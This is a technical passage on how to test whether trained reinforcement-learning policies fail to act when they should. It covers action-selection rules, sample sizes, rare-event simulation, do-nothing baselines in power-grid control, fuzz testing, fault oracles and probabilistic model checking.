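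To measure how much the action-selection rule matters, Keshari tested the same weights on the same unseen levels with both sampling and greedy selection. In the game Miner, sampling scored 5.93, about five times the random policy's 1.17, while greedy selection scored only 0.60, which is worse than chance. In Fruitbot, greedy selection did better than sampling, scoring 25.79 against 22.89.

Keshari suggests that the greedy policy scored below the random policy in Miner because a greedy policy can repeat a failing path that a random choice would eventually break. Another possible cause was that the policy split its probability among equivalent actions, since several of ProcGen's 15 actions have identical effects in a given game. But when Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before picking the most likely, the score in Miner stayed below the random policy's. All 11 projects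 that tested on unseen levels sampled the actions of the policies in question, and in 9 of them the test code did not explicitly set a rule for choosing actions.

Continuous controls raise the same problem. A policy for a robot's joint may output an average force and add random noise to it. If the average is zero, the joint twitches during tests with noise but stays still once the noise is switched off for deployment. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses how switching off the noise affects a policy trained under constraints, and *Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation* (2026) proves separate guarantees for the sampled and greedy versions of one learned policy. A checker who doesn't know which version will be deployed should test both and report each result.

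### How many runs are enough

A single intervention refutes the claim that a policy never intervenes, but showing that it intervenes reliably takes more runs. If the policy responds in time in a fraction p of triggered runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it responds in time in all of n triggered runs is pⁿ. For p = 0.95 and n = 59, that chance is about 4.8%, and it is lower for any smaller p. So if the policy responds in time in all 59 runs, the checker can conclude with 95% confidence that it does so at least 95% of the time. Supporting a response rate of 99% at the same confidence takes 299 runs without a failure.

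| Conclusion, at 95% confidence | Triggered runs needed |
|---|---|
| Response rate of at least 95%, with no failures | 59 |
| Response rate of at least 95%, with one failure | 93 |
| Response rate of at least 95%, with two failures | 124 |
| Response rate of at least 99%, with no failures | 299 |
| Response rate known to within 0.05 | 738 |
| Response rate known to within 0.01 | About 18,400 |

A check that allows no failures rejects many good policies. A policy that responds 99% of the time gets through 59 runs without a failure only about 55% of the time. The same policy passes about 76% of the time if the checker does 93 runs and allows one failure, and about 87% of the time if the checker does 124 runs and allows up to two.

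The checker has to fix the number of runs and the number of permitted failures in advance. If the checker instead repeats batches of 59 runs until one has no failures, a policy with a response rate of exactly 95% has about a 63% chance of passing within 20 batches.

By the same arithmetic, if a policy never intervenes in n runs, a checker can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true intervention rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 5%. After 1,000 runs without an intervention, the policy might still intervene in up to 0.3% of runs.

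The last two rows of the table come from Hoeffding's bound, which holds whatever the true rate is. After n independent runs, the chance that the observed rate is wrong by ε or more is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

Setting this to 5% gives n = ln(40) / (2ε²), which is about 18,400 runs when ε is 0.01. The bound is conservative, and the usual normal approximation gives about 9,600 runs when the true rate is 50% and about 1,800 when it is 95%.

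All these formulas apply to independent runs, not steps. A policy that freezes for 1,000 steps after one trigger has failed once, and 59 triggers within a single run may all share the same unusual circumstances. To find out whether a training method tends to produce passive policies, the checker has to train several policies with it. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained ten policies with each method in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots, and averaged over 128 evaluation runs. Their margins of error narrowed quickly up to five policies and slowly after that.

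A larger sample doesn't correct for testing the wrong version of a policy. If the checker samples actions from the policy that intervenes with probability 0.4 at every step, that policy has about a 70% chance of passing the 59-run test with a ten-step deadline, even though its greedy version never intervenes.

The larger samples may be impractical on real machines. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of ways to judge robot policies, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out that real runs take physical time, which limits how many a tester can collect. At five minutes each, 299 runs take about 25 hours and 18,400 take 64 days. Testers can instead use a simulator or a *world model*, a trained network that generates video of what would happen next. Each generated run must end in the same success or failure as the real one would, a property that Wan and colleagues call outcome preservation. Otherwise,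 a generated run may show success where the real robot would have failed. Testers can check for outcome preservation by repeating a sample of the runs on the real machine.

### When the trigger is rare

If a trigger occurs in one run in 1,000, a checker needs about 59,000 ordinary runs to collect 59 triggered ones. Starting each test in a triggered state avoids the extra runs, but the result then depends on which starting states the tester chooses. Two techniques from rare-event simulation reduce the computation needed while keeping the natural mixture of situations.

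*Importance sampling* makes the trigger more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Suppose the warning lights at a railway crossing come on in 0.1% of runs, and the tester raises this to 50%. Each run in which the lights come on gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, its true probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator. In 1,000 runs, the lights come on about 500 times. If the policy misses the deadline in 50 of these, the estimated chance of a missed deadline in an ordinary run is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary simulation would take about 500,000 runs to produce 50 misses.

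The method becomes unreliable if the tester changes the odds at many steps, because the corrections multiply and a few runs with very large weights can dominate the estimate. Every way of missing a deadline in the original simulator must also remain possible in the altered one. Otherwise the estimate will be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the results.

*Splitting* does not change the probabilities, and it suits triggers that build up in stages. For example, a power line might pass two milder levels of stress before it overloads, with a 1/10 chance of reaching each of the three stages from the one before. The tester starts 1,000 runs, saves the simulator's state in the 100 or so that reach the first level, and starts 1,000 new runs from copies of those states. About 100 of these reach the second level, and a third round of 1,000 produces about 100 overloads. The estimated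 probability of an overload is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The 3,000 partial runs produce about as many overloads as 100,000 complete runs would.

Each copy must include the policy's memory. It also needs fresh random numbers, because otherwise the copies may all repeat the same run. Many of the final runs share ancestors, so the checker can't treat them as independent trials in the formulas above. The checker can get a usable margin of error by repeating the whole procedure several times and comparing the results.

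### Low cost and little achieved

In *constrained* reinforcement learning, an agent has to earn reward while keeping its cost, the measure of harm, below a limit, and researchers usually report both numbers. Wagner and colleagues compared their training method, SB-TRPO, with ten others on simulated robots, with the cost limit set to zero. Results for three of the methods on two tasks were:

| Task | Training method | Episodes without a violation | Average reward |
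|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Velocity | C-TRPO | 100% | 4.2 |
| Hopper Velocity | CPO | 100% | 880 |
| Hopper Velocity | SB-TRPO | 100% | 860 |
| Point Goal | C-TRPO | 88% | −2.5 |
| Point Goal | CPO | 86% | −1.5 |
| Point Goal | SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 |

In Hopper Velocity, a one-legged robot has to move under a speed limit. All three methods have a perfect safety record, but C-TRPO earned less than 1% of the reward that the other two did. Its robot may have barely moved or fallen over at the start, since either would keep it under the limit. The reward and safety scores don't show which happened, but a record of the robot's actions and positions would.

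In Point Goal, a robot has to reach goals without entering hazards. Of the 11 methods, C-TRPO had the most episodes without a violation and the lowest reward. SB-TRPO made progress on the task but violated the constraint in about a third of its episodes, so its policy isn't obviously the one to deploy either. These results are averages over the last 50 episodes of training, so they describe the training methods better than they describe any one frozen policy.

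Some measures combine reward and violations into one score. Wagner and colleagues use a *safe reward*, which counts any episode with a violation as 0, so an idle policy that earns nothing scores 0 instead of looking perfect. The measure is misleading when rewards are negative, because a violation then improves the score. For example, C-TRPO's score in Point Goal rises from −2.5 to −2.2.

For the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues count a method as winning a task only if it earns the highest reward among the methods that stay under the cost limit. They also report how often each method was safe, and a motionless agent could do well on that measure in many tasks. It would do badly in Spider Lift, where the robot incurs a cost whenever certain legs touch the ground, even if it is standing still.

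*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two policies trained with the same learning algorithm. The one trained only for reward earned a reward of about 0.1 with a cost of about 80, and the one trained only to avoid cost earned about −0.1 with a cost near 0.

Westley and Rens found a similar effect in a simulated taxi. In some places, every move risked violating a constraint. When the agent took the move with the highest expected reward or the lowest expected violation, some violations occurred, but when it took no action there were none. A count of violations alone would therefore rate inaction as the best choice. Westley and Rens consider inaction promising where safety comes first, although they note that somebody might have to reposition a physical robot by hand.

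### Power grids, where doing nothing is a serious rival

An electricity grid can often run for days without anyone touching its controls. But if a line stays overloaded, it disconnects and its power shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn until the grid collapses. A controller can prevent this by switching the connections at a substation or changing how much each generator produces. Since most moments need no intervention, a policy that never intervenes is a natural baseline. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that the main competition in this field gives doing nothing a score of 0.

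*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) measured how long different policies kept a simulated grid of 14 substations running. DQN and PPO are widely used training methods.

| Policy | Average steps survived, out of 8,064 |
|---|---|
| DQN | 89 |
| Do nothing | 847 |
| PPO, adjusting generators | 1,670 |
| PPO, switching connections | 3,250 |
| Best policy, which plans ahead by searching through future actions | 7,937 |

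At five minutes a step, the grid lasts almost three days if no one acts and about seven hours under the DQN policy. The policy must have been intervening, because doing nothing would have kept the grid up almost ten times as long. Without this do-nothing baseline, you could not tell from the seven-hour figure that the policy's actions did harm.

The do-nothing baseline also shows which test episodes are informative. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) compares four policies on 100 unseen three-week episodes. The do-nothing baseline survived the full three weeks in 3 episodes, a PPO policy did so in 37, and a small decision tree trained to imitate the PPO policy did so in 59. Surviving those first 3 episodes is no evidence that a policy can intervene, because they need no action. In another episode, all four policies failed at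 about the same time, so that episode doesn't distinguish them.

Dmitruka and Freivalds also counted the PPO policy's actions in stressed states, where at least one line was above 85% of its capacity. The policy used 149 of its 219 possible actions, but it chose two far more often than the others, about 2,700 and 1,540 times. Each of these two actions sets one substation's connections to a particular arrangement, which changes nothing if the substation is already arranged that way. In such cases, the checker should record both each command and the state of the grid after it.

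Part of the tree's advantage over the PPO policy it imitated may come from how the two select actions. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the PPO policy's randomness sometimes led it to poor choices, whereas the tree always chooses the same action in the same state. They also trained the tree only on stressed states. They don't report results for the PPO policy with greedy action selection, which would have shown how much the randomness mattered.

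Controlling a power grid well depends largely on knowing when to leave it alone. In *RL2Grid*, a benchmark developed with grid operators, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) added a rule to several learning methods. The controller does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity, and the learned policy chooses actions only when a line exceeds that. On a grid of 14 substations, the rule raised the average share of a month that the controller kept the grid running from 7% to 86% for DQN and from 74% to 99% for PPO.

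The rule and the network form one policy, so the checker has to test them together. The rule's trigger is a line above 95%, and the counts should focus on the steps where that happens, because the overall share of watching hardly distinguishes a policy that always responds from one that often fails to. If those steps make up 5% of the total, a policy that responds to all of them watches in 95% of all steps, and one that responds to only three in five watches in 97%.

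Marchesini and colleagues don't report a separate result for doing nothing, so some of their scores are hard to interpret. On a grid of 36 substations, PPO survived 6% of the month on its own and 17% with the rule. Without that baseline, a reader can't tell whether the learned part of the combined policy helps.

They also trained a version of PPO with explicit limits on harm. It controlled the 14-substation grid poorly and had worse overloads than the unconstrained agents. On a grid, waiting can cause an overload, so an agent that rarely acts can still do a lot of harm.

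### Lazy agents in teams

Action counts are harder to interpret when several agents share one reward, because an agent can collect the full reward while its partners do the work. Peter Sunehag and colleagues called this the *lazy agent* problem in their work on training teams. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's experiments tend to interfere with it and lower the shared reward, so the second learns to do little. According to *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), the problem persists in teams of language models.

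The watching baseline provides a test. The checker replaces one agent with a watching one, keeps the others frozen, and runs both teams from the same starting states with the same random events. The agent's contribution is

(score of the full team) − (score of the team with that agent only watching).

A result near zero means the agent adds nothing in those situations, and a negative one means the team does better without its interventions. Using the same random events for both teams reduces the noise. If the difference still has a standard deviation of 20 points across pairs of runs, the checker needs about 385 pairs to measure the average difference to within 2 points.

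Replacing one agent at a time can give the wrong answer when agents can cover for each other. In the table below, agent A does all the work in the first team, while either agent can do the whole job in the second.

| Agents replaced by watching ones | First team's score | Second team's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| A | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The test correctly gives B a contribution of zero in the first team. In the second team, it gives both agents zero, although the team fails when both only watch. The checker can correct this by starting with every agent watching, switching the real agents on one by one, and averaging each agent's effect over all possible orders. This average, the *Shapley value*, is 100 for A and 0 for B in the first team, and 50 for each in the second. A team of ten has 1,024 combinations of real and watching agents, so in larger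 teams the checker would try a random sample of orders.

A large drop in the score doesn't always mean that the replaced agent was useful. Its motionless replacement may block a corridor, or its partners may wait for a signal that never comes. If the task allows it, the checker can remove the agent completely and see whether the score still drops.

Researchers have also measured how much one language-model agent's messages change what the other agents do next, by regenerating or hiding a message. This measures influence, which is different from contribution, because an agent that keeps sending its partners wrong answers has a lot of influence even though the team would score higher without its messages.

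A lone agent may be right to wait, and an agent on a team may have nothing to do because its partners can manage without it. The replacement test is therefore most informative when it starts from states where the task requires every agent, such as when one robot must hold a door open while another carries a load through. An agent that adds nothing in these states has failed to respond to its trigger, even if the team scores well elsewhere.

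## Searching for situations where the policy wrongly waits

Counting how often a policy responds to a trigger works well when the policy fails in a sizeable fraction of the tests, but it can miss a rarer fault. Suppose a car drives off the railway crossing in every ordinary test but stays put when heavy rain, low sun and a stopped truck ahead occur together. If each condition independently occurs in 1 in 100 random runs, all three occur together in an average of one run in a million.

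A directed search can find it much sooner. Before each run, the tester redraws one of the three conditions, chosen at random, and keeps the change only if the car then takes longer to start moving. On average, it takes 100 runs to find the first condition, 150 more for the second and 300 more for the third, about 550 in total. This works only if each condition delays the car a little by itself. If the car responds normally until all three are present, the tester can't tell which changes to keep, and the search does no better than chance.

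### Fuzzing a policy

*Fuzz testing*, or fuzzing, is a standard way to look for crashes in software. The tester starts with a set of inputs, called seeds, and runs the program on many altered copies of them. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) applies the method to trained agents, with the policy held fixed throughout. The input is then a starting state, such as the positions of the cars and the weather. A typical loop, similar to the one in *MDPFuzz* (2021), goes like this:

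1. Run the policy from each seed and score the run by how close it came to a fault.
2. Pick a seed, favouring those with promising scores, and alter it slightly.
3. Run the policy from the altered state. If the run contains a fault, record it.
4. If the run comes closer to a fault than its parent did, add the altered state to the seeds. Go back to step 2 until the time runs out.

A natural way to score inaction is by how much time remains before the deadline when the policy acts. If the car must start moving within 19 seconds, a run in which it starts after 4 seconds has 15 seconds to spare, and one in which it starts after 18 has only 1. The search keeps the starting states with the least time to spare. This directed search is most useful for policies that usually act. If a policy never acts, the scores can't guide the search, but the first test in which it should act exposes the problem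 anyway.

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzers with random testing. They gave each method 12 hours per environment and repeated every experiment five times. An updated version of MDPFuzz found the most distinct failures in all three environments:

| Environment | What counts as a failure | Found by random testing | Found by MDPFuzz |
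|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, a weak car in a valley | Not reaching the hilltop within 200 steps | 5,731 | 5,861 |
| BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot | Falling within 300 steps | 8,026 | 11,945 |
| CARLA, a driving simulator | Colliding, or not arriving within 200 steps | 157 | 291 |

The middle column matters most for detecting passivity. A car that sits in the valley or never leaves its parking space fails the test, but a walking robot that managed to stand still for 300 steps would pass.

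In MountainCar, the directed search found only 2% more failures than random testing, and four of the five fuzzers found fewer. Elaborate guidance takes computing time that random testing uses for more runs. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) even reports that MDPFuzz did better without the part that steers it towards unfamiliar behaviour. The advantage in CARLA is larger but uncertain, because MDPFuzz's results there varied widely between repetitions.

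A few faults may also cause many of the failures. When Kang and colleagues grouped the CARLA failures by similarity of behaviour, those found by MDPFuzz fell into two groups, while those found by random testing fell into about six on average. Different fuzzers rarely found failures from the same starting states, which is a reason to run more than one.

The proportion of failures in a directed search doesn't measure how often the policy will fail in use, because the search is designed to find failures. About 15% of MDPFuzz's CARLA runs failed, compared with 7% of random runs. Directed search also changes how often the policy takes each action. In a simulated moon landing, *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing policies, recorded more firing of the left engine under directed search, while the same policy favoured the main engine in random tests. To estimate a rate, a checker has to use random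 runs or correct for how the search changed the odds.

### Which waits are faults

A search needs a *test oracle*, a procedure for deciding whether the policy's behaviour in a test was a fault. A collision is easy to recognize as a fault, but a wait is a fault only if the policy could have done something better.

A robot stands in the left cell of the middle row of a three-by-three grid, and it has four steps to reach the right cell of that row. At each step it either waits or moves one cell to the right. Meanwhile, a trolley rolls down the middle column, one cell per step, and then leaves the grid. The two move at the same time and collide if they end a step in the same cell. If the robot only waits, it passes through these states:

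| Trolley | Steps left | If the robot moves now | If the robot waits now | The wait is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cell | 4 | It collides with the trolley | It can still arrive in time | Correct |
| Centre cell | 3 | It can arrive with a step to spare | It can still arrive in time | Unnecessary but harmless |
| Bottom cell | 2 | It can arrive on the last step | It can no longer arrive in time | A fault |
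| Gone | 1 | It is already too late | It is already too late | Not a fault |

A series of studies from Saarland University in Germany and its partners gives these judgements a general form. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, start with a value for each policy π and state s. If the aim is to reach a goal, V^π(s) is 1 when the policy reaches the goal from s and 0 when it doesn't. V\*(s) is the best value that any policy achieves from s. The state is a *bug* if

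|V\*(s) − V^π(s)| > 0,

which here means that the policy misses a goal that another policy would reach. For the robot that always waits, the first three states in the table are bugs and the last is not.

A bug means that something goes wrong later in the run, but it doesn't identify the decision responsible. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) defines that decision as a *fault*, a state and action where the agent could guarantee avoiding failure before the action but not after it. The robot's only fault is waiting when the trolley is in the bottom cell. The earlier states are bugs, but the robot could still guarantee avoiding failure after its decisions there.

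Without the four-step limit, none of the waits would be a fault, because the robot could still arrive after any of them. Steinmetz and colleagues give a similar example with two states, each with one action that leads to the goal and another that leads to the other state. A policy that keeps switching between the two never reaches the goal, even though it could still do so after every switch. They therefore define bugs by the outcome of the whole run. A checker needs a deadline to identify the particular wait that makes the robot fail.

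### Finding something better than waiting

The most direct oracle is a planner, a program that searches for a way to reach the goal from the state where the policy waited. If it finds one, the policy had a better option. Steinmetz and colleagues tested this approach on ten standard planning problems, using policies built from ASNets, a type of neural network. Their fuzzer made test states by taking up to five random actions from earlier test states, favouring actions that led to states from which the policy took a long time to finish. In a block-stacking problem, this bias raised the share of test states that were bugs from 8.5% to 64.4%, but in a variant of the problem it lowered the share from 5.9% to 1.1%.

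They then compared an exact oracle, which determined whether the goal was reachable at all, with a cheaper *lookahead* oracle. The lookahead tries short sequences of actions, at most two in these experiments, and then returns control to the policy. If the policy now reaches the goal, the original state was a bug. The figures below are averages over the problems in each domain:

| Domain | Test states where the policy missed the goal | Share of these where the goal was reachable | Share confirmed by lookahead |
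|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 100 of 151 | 100% | 97.8% |
| Blocksworld | 116 of 145 | 100% | 65.3% |
| VisitAll | 76 of 79 | 100% | 19.8% |
| Floortile | 185 of 186 | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Spanner | 140 of 143 | 0% | 0% |

In Spanner, the policy missed the goal from nearly every test state, but none of these misses was a bug, because the random actions had already made the goal unreachable. A tester without an oracle would have reported 140 faults per problem. In the first three domains, the agent can undo the effects of any action, so the goal stays reachable and every miss is a bug. By the same reasoning, if the agent can always recover, a policy is wrong wherever it waits forever short of a reachable goal. This rule is the oracle for passivity that needs the least computation.

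The lookahead oracle relies on the tested policy to complete the task after the lookahead ends, so it can't confirm a bug in a policy that always waits unless the lookahead itself can reach the goal. From the starting state, two actions can take the robot only as far as the centre cell, where the policy would wait again. The oracle therefore misses the bug in the starting state but finds it one step later, when two moves are enough to reach the goal.

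Steinmetz and colleagues also examined whether quick estimates could replace the search for a better course of action. Planning programs often compute optimistic bounds, which may overrate a state but never underrate it. If such a bound shows that the goal is out of reach, the policy's failure to reach it isn't a bug. An optimistic bound can't confirm a bug, though, because the best achievable result may be worse than the bound. They prove that confirming a bug with bounds always amounts to having a guaranteed result that is better than the policy's own.

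Any planner must also work from the same information as the policy. In the tiger problem, a planner with access to the tiger's location would open the safe door at once, so even the policy's first listen would count as a mistake. If a planner stops at a time limit without finding a better course of action, that doesn't prove waiting was right.

### Small departures, easier versions and trusted policies

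Jain and colleagues also use a narrower comparison, in which the alternative policy may depart from the tested one at most r times in any run. If one departure is enough, changing a single decision would avoid the failure from that state. The smallest r that is enough therefore measures how much is wrong with the policy. Passive policies tend to require many departures. For the robot that always waits, the alternative has to depart twice, because the robot would also wait in the centre cell, so a test with r = 1 finds nothing wrong. For a robot that waits at the start but keeps moving once it has begun, one departure is enough. If a pump needs restarting every hour and the tested policy never restarts it, no finite r is large enough, because a correct policy would have to keep departing forever. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, limiting the departures to one or two did not make bugs quicker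 to confirm, and it left many of them unconfirmed.

Another approach, which needs no planner, is to compare two related tests and look for a contradiction. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) uses comparisons based on making a task easier. If the policy solves a task, it should also solve the easier version. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to design such comparisons automatically for planning problems. *Gimitest* applied the idea to a policy that balances a pole on a cart, where starting with the pole closer to upright makes the task easier. It found more than 100 starting positions from which the policy kept the pole balanced, even though the policy dropped the pole from an easier position.

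For the tiger, stronger evidence makes the decision easier, so an agent is inconsistent if it opens the right door when the left side leads by two but keeps listening when it leads by three. For the robot, removing the trolley makes the task easier, so a robot that crosses behind the trolley should not wait in an empty grid. The method can't catch a policy that always waits, because such a policy fails both the hard and easy versions. The method also depends on the change making the task easier. Moving a car closer to the exit of a crossing shortens its route but may also put it behind a stopped truck.

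A tester can also run a second, trusted policy from the same state. Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if an independently trained policy succeeded on the same input. In random tests, the policies under test failed 1.1% of the time in MountainCar, 1.6% in BipedalWalker and 7.2% in CARLA. The trusted policies never failed in the first two and failed 2.5% of the time in CARLA. This comparison misses any fault that the two policies share. If the trusted policy for the grid moves only after the trolley has left, it also runs out of time, and the tester wrongly concludes that the task was impossible. Policies trained with the same penalties on acting are likely to share this kind of caution, so a hand-written rule that acts promptly may be a better reference when testing for passivity. Where chance affects the result, the tester should also repeat both policies' runs, because one success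 may be luck.

### Deciding whether failure was avoidable

Jain and colleagues' system tests for unsafe outcomes, not missed goals, so it can catch a policy that wrongly waits only when the waiting leads to harm. They call a policy safe from a given state if none of its possible runs from there meets a stated condition for harm, and they call a state safe if some policy is safe from it. Reaching the goal only ends the run, and going round in circles forever counts as safe. The robot that always waits never collides with the trolley, so under this definition it has no bugs.

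The first of the system's three stages is a fuzzer that controls the outcomes of chance events. Where an action has several possible outcomes, such as brakes that may or may not respond, the fuzzer favors the one that brings the run closer to harm. It measures closeness by how far the numbers describing the state are from meeting the harm condition. If several outcomes tie, it can look further ahead until the tie is broken. Over 13 benchmarks, with 1,000 attempts by each version of the fuzzer on each problem, this method found many more unsafe runs than picking outcomes at random. It made no difference in the four control problems, where chance plays no part once the run has started, and no version found an unsafe run in the block-stacking problems.

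In the second stage, an oracle checks whether a safe alternative existed. The most effective algorithm, *TarjanSafe*, explores one action at a time and accepts an action only if all its possible outcomes are safe. If it returns to a state it is still exploring, it provisionally treats the loop as safe, then confirms this after checking everything the loop depends on. It settled almost every test state in a fraction of a second, often by finding a loop that the agent could repeat forever. The third stage works backwards along the unsafe run to find the faulty decision. TarjanSafe found faults in 86% of the unsafe runs, nearly always exactly one per run.

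However, TarjanSafe can be very slow on some problems. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) construct a chain of layers in which each action may lead to either of two states in the next layer. A chain with d layers has 2d + 2 states but 2^d routes, and TarjanSafe follows every route. With 40 layers, it follows about a trillion routes through 82 states.

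One alternative starts from the harmful states and works backwards. It marks an action as unsafe if any of its outcomes is unsafe, marks a state as unsafe if all its actions are unsafe, and repeats until nothing changes. The running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions, but the method ran out of memory on the benchmarks because they contain too many harmful states to list.

Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm, *iPI*, is a form of policy iteration, which improves a policy in rounds. It starts with a candidate policy and follows it until it meets a state known to be unsafe. It then goes back one state and tries another action. If every action there is unsafe, it marks that state as unsafe too and goes back again. Each unsuccessful round proves at least one more state unsafe, so a search over n states takes at most n rounds. With m actions in total across all states and at most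 b outcomes per action, the time taken is at worst proportional to bm for each round and bmn for the whole search. On the earlier benchmarks, iPI was about as fast as TarjanSafe and settled almost every state within a second. On a version of Flappy Bird in which a bird must dodge obstacles forever, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's when a safe course existed.

### Making a missed deadline count as harm

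A checker can use the same algorithms to detect passivity by adding a counter to the state. The counter starts at the trigger, goes up by one at each step and stops when the policy makes the required intervention. The condition for harm becomes "a collision has happened, or the counter has passed the deadline". With this change, the robot that always waits is unsafe from the start, and the fault analysis identifies the wait that occurs when the trolley is in the bottom cell. The fuzzer also benefits, because its measure of distance from harm now includes the time remaining.

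The counter can multiply the number of states by roughly the length of the deadline, which is 190 steps for the car on the crossing. It also removes the endless loops of waiting that let the algorithms prove safety so quickly, so the published running times may not apply once the counter is added.

A more serious difficulty is that the definition requires certainty. If the robot's wheels may slip at any step, no policy can guarantee arrival within four steps. The starting state then counts as unsafe and failure as unavoidable, so a robot that never tries is not at fault under the definition. The checker can avoid this by requiring an attempt instead of a success, since a policy can always guarantee that it will try. The checker can also use probabilities, since Steinmetz and colleagues' definition allows the value of a policy to be the fraction of its runs that reach the goal. A wait is then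 a fault if it lowers the best achievable fraction by more than some tolerance. But if each wait lowers it by half a percentage point and the tolerance is one point, a policy can lose 50 points over 100 waits without a recorded fault, so the checker should also compare whole runs.

### Testing safety and performance together

An earlier method, from Tappler and colleagues' *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), covers both harm and missed goals. They tested agents trained to play the video game Super Mario Bros. They first ran a search that tries actions in the game itself and backs up whenever Mario dies, until it completes the level. Where chance affects the result, the search repeats each action. For example, 22 repetitions give about a 90% chance of seeing, at least once, an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. The search produces a *reference trace*, a sequence of actions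 that solves the task. The points where the search backed up are *boundary states*, from which a wrong action can make death unavoidable.

The safety tests put the agent at or near a boundary state and let it play for 40 steps. A test fails if Mario dies. The agent limited to running and jumping to the right failed 10% of the basic tests, and one with a larger set of moves failed about 38%. An agent that survived the 40 steps without making any progress would still pass.

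The performance tests cover that case. A fuzzer alters and recombines the reference trace over 50 generations, favouring action sequences that earn a high reward or visit new states. The tester plays the first part of one of these sequences, lets the agent take over, and compares its final reward with what the rest of the sequence would have earned. If the agent regularly earns less, the tester can conclude that better behaviour was available without knowing the best possible score. The standard is modest, since a fixed sequence can't react to what happens. But when the agents took over early in the level, only the well-trained agent limited to moving right beat it. The search took minutes on a laptop and the fuzzing a few hours, while training the agents had taken several days on a computing cluster.

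Among agents trained for 20,000 rounds, the one that died least often in the safety tests also earned the lowest reward. This agent could run left as well as right, so it may have stayed alive partly by not advancing. After 80,000 rounds, the safest agent earned the highest reward.

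## Calculating the probability of action in a finite model

A search can show that a policy sometimes waits when it should act, but not how often it will do so in use. If the environment is small enough to write down as a finite model, a checker can calculate that frequency instead of estimating it from samples. This method, *probabilistic model checking*, accounts for every possible run, including those too rare to appear in tests.

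### Turning a policy into a Markov chain

An MDP leaves the choice of action open, and a fixed policy settles it. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, the probability of moving from s to s′ is

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) T(s, a, s′).

The result is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each one to the next. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the sum has only one term.

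The checking program can build the chain step by step, starting from the initial state. For each state, it runs the policy to get an action and adds any new states that the action can lead to, until no more appear. The chain therefore leaves out any state that the policy never reaches.

The chain has to use the same rule for selecting actions as the deployed agent, including any rule that overrides the policy. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, describes software that takes the first available action in alphabetical order when the network's chosen action is unavailable. If that first action is "do nothing", a network that keeps choosing unavailable actions is passive in practice. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, build chains by querying a language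 model once in each reachable state. In their share-trading task, any illegal choice counts as "hold", so a model that keeps choosing "sell" when it has no shares is also passive.

### Adding memory to the state

A good policy for the tiger problem depends on the sounds heard so far, so the chain must track the policy's memory as well as the environment's state. Each state of the chain is a pair (s, m), where s is the state of the environment and m is the content of the memory. At each step, the action affects s, and the resulting observation updates m.

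A policy can open a door as soon as it has heard the tiger d more times on one side than on the other. Such a policy stores only the current lead. With d = 3, the tiger can be on either side and the lead can take five values before the agent opens a door, which makes ten states. Two more states record whether the agent opened the safe door or the tiger's, for a total of 12.

Some tools accept only policies without memory. For these tools, Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, suggests adding the relevant history to the state, but warns that this increases the number of states. The increase can be very large if the memory is a neural network's internal vector, because almost every history may produce a different vector. If the agent hears one of two sounds at each step, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten steps and about 10³⁰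 after a hundred. An exact calculation for such a policy is practical only over short periods, unless the checker can prove that many memories lead to the same behaviour.

### Working backwards from the deadline

Let xₙ(s) be the probability that the policy intervenes within n steps, starting from state s. In states where it has already intervened, the value is 1. In all other states, x₀ is 0, because no time is left. The remaining values follow from

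xₙ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) xₙ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The chance of acting within n steps is the average of the chances in the next states with one step fewer, weighted by how likely each next state is.

For the tiger policy with d = 3, the two sides are symmetrical, so this calculation needs only the size of the lead. The first sound always creates a lead of one. That lead points to the correct side with probability 0.85, so the next sound extends it with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 and cancels it with probability 0.255. By the same reasoning, the next sound extends a lead of two with probability 0.829. These are the resulting chances that the agent opens a door in time:

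| Listens left | No lead | Lead of one | Lead of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.829 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.829 |
| 3 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.935 |
| 4 | 0.618 | 0.854 | 0.935 |
| 10 | 0.979 | 0.992 | 0.996 |

For example, the entry for a lead of one with four listens left is 0.745 × 0.935 + 0.255 × 0.618 = 0.854. An agent that starts with no lead has a 97.9% chance of opening a door within ten listens.

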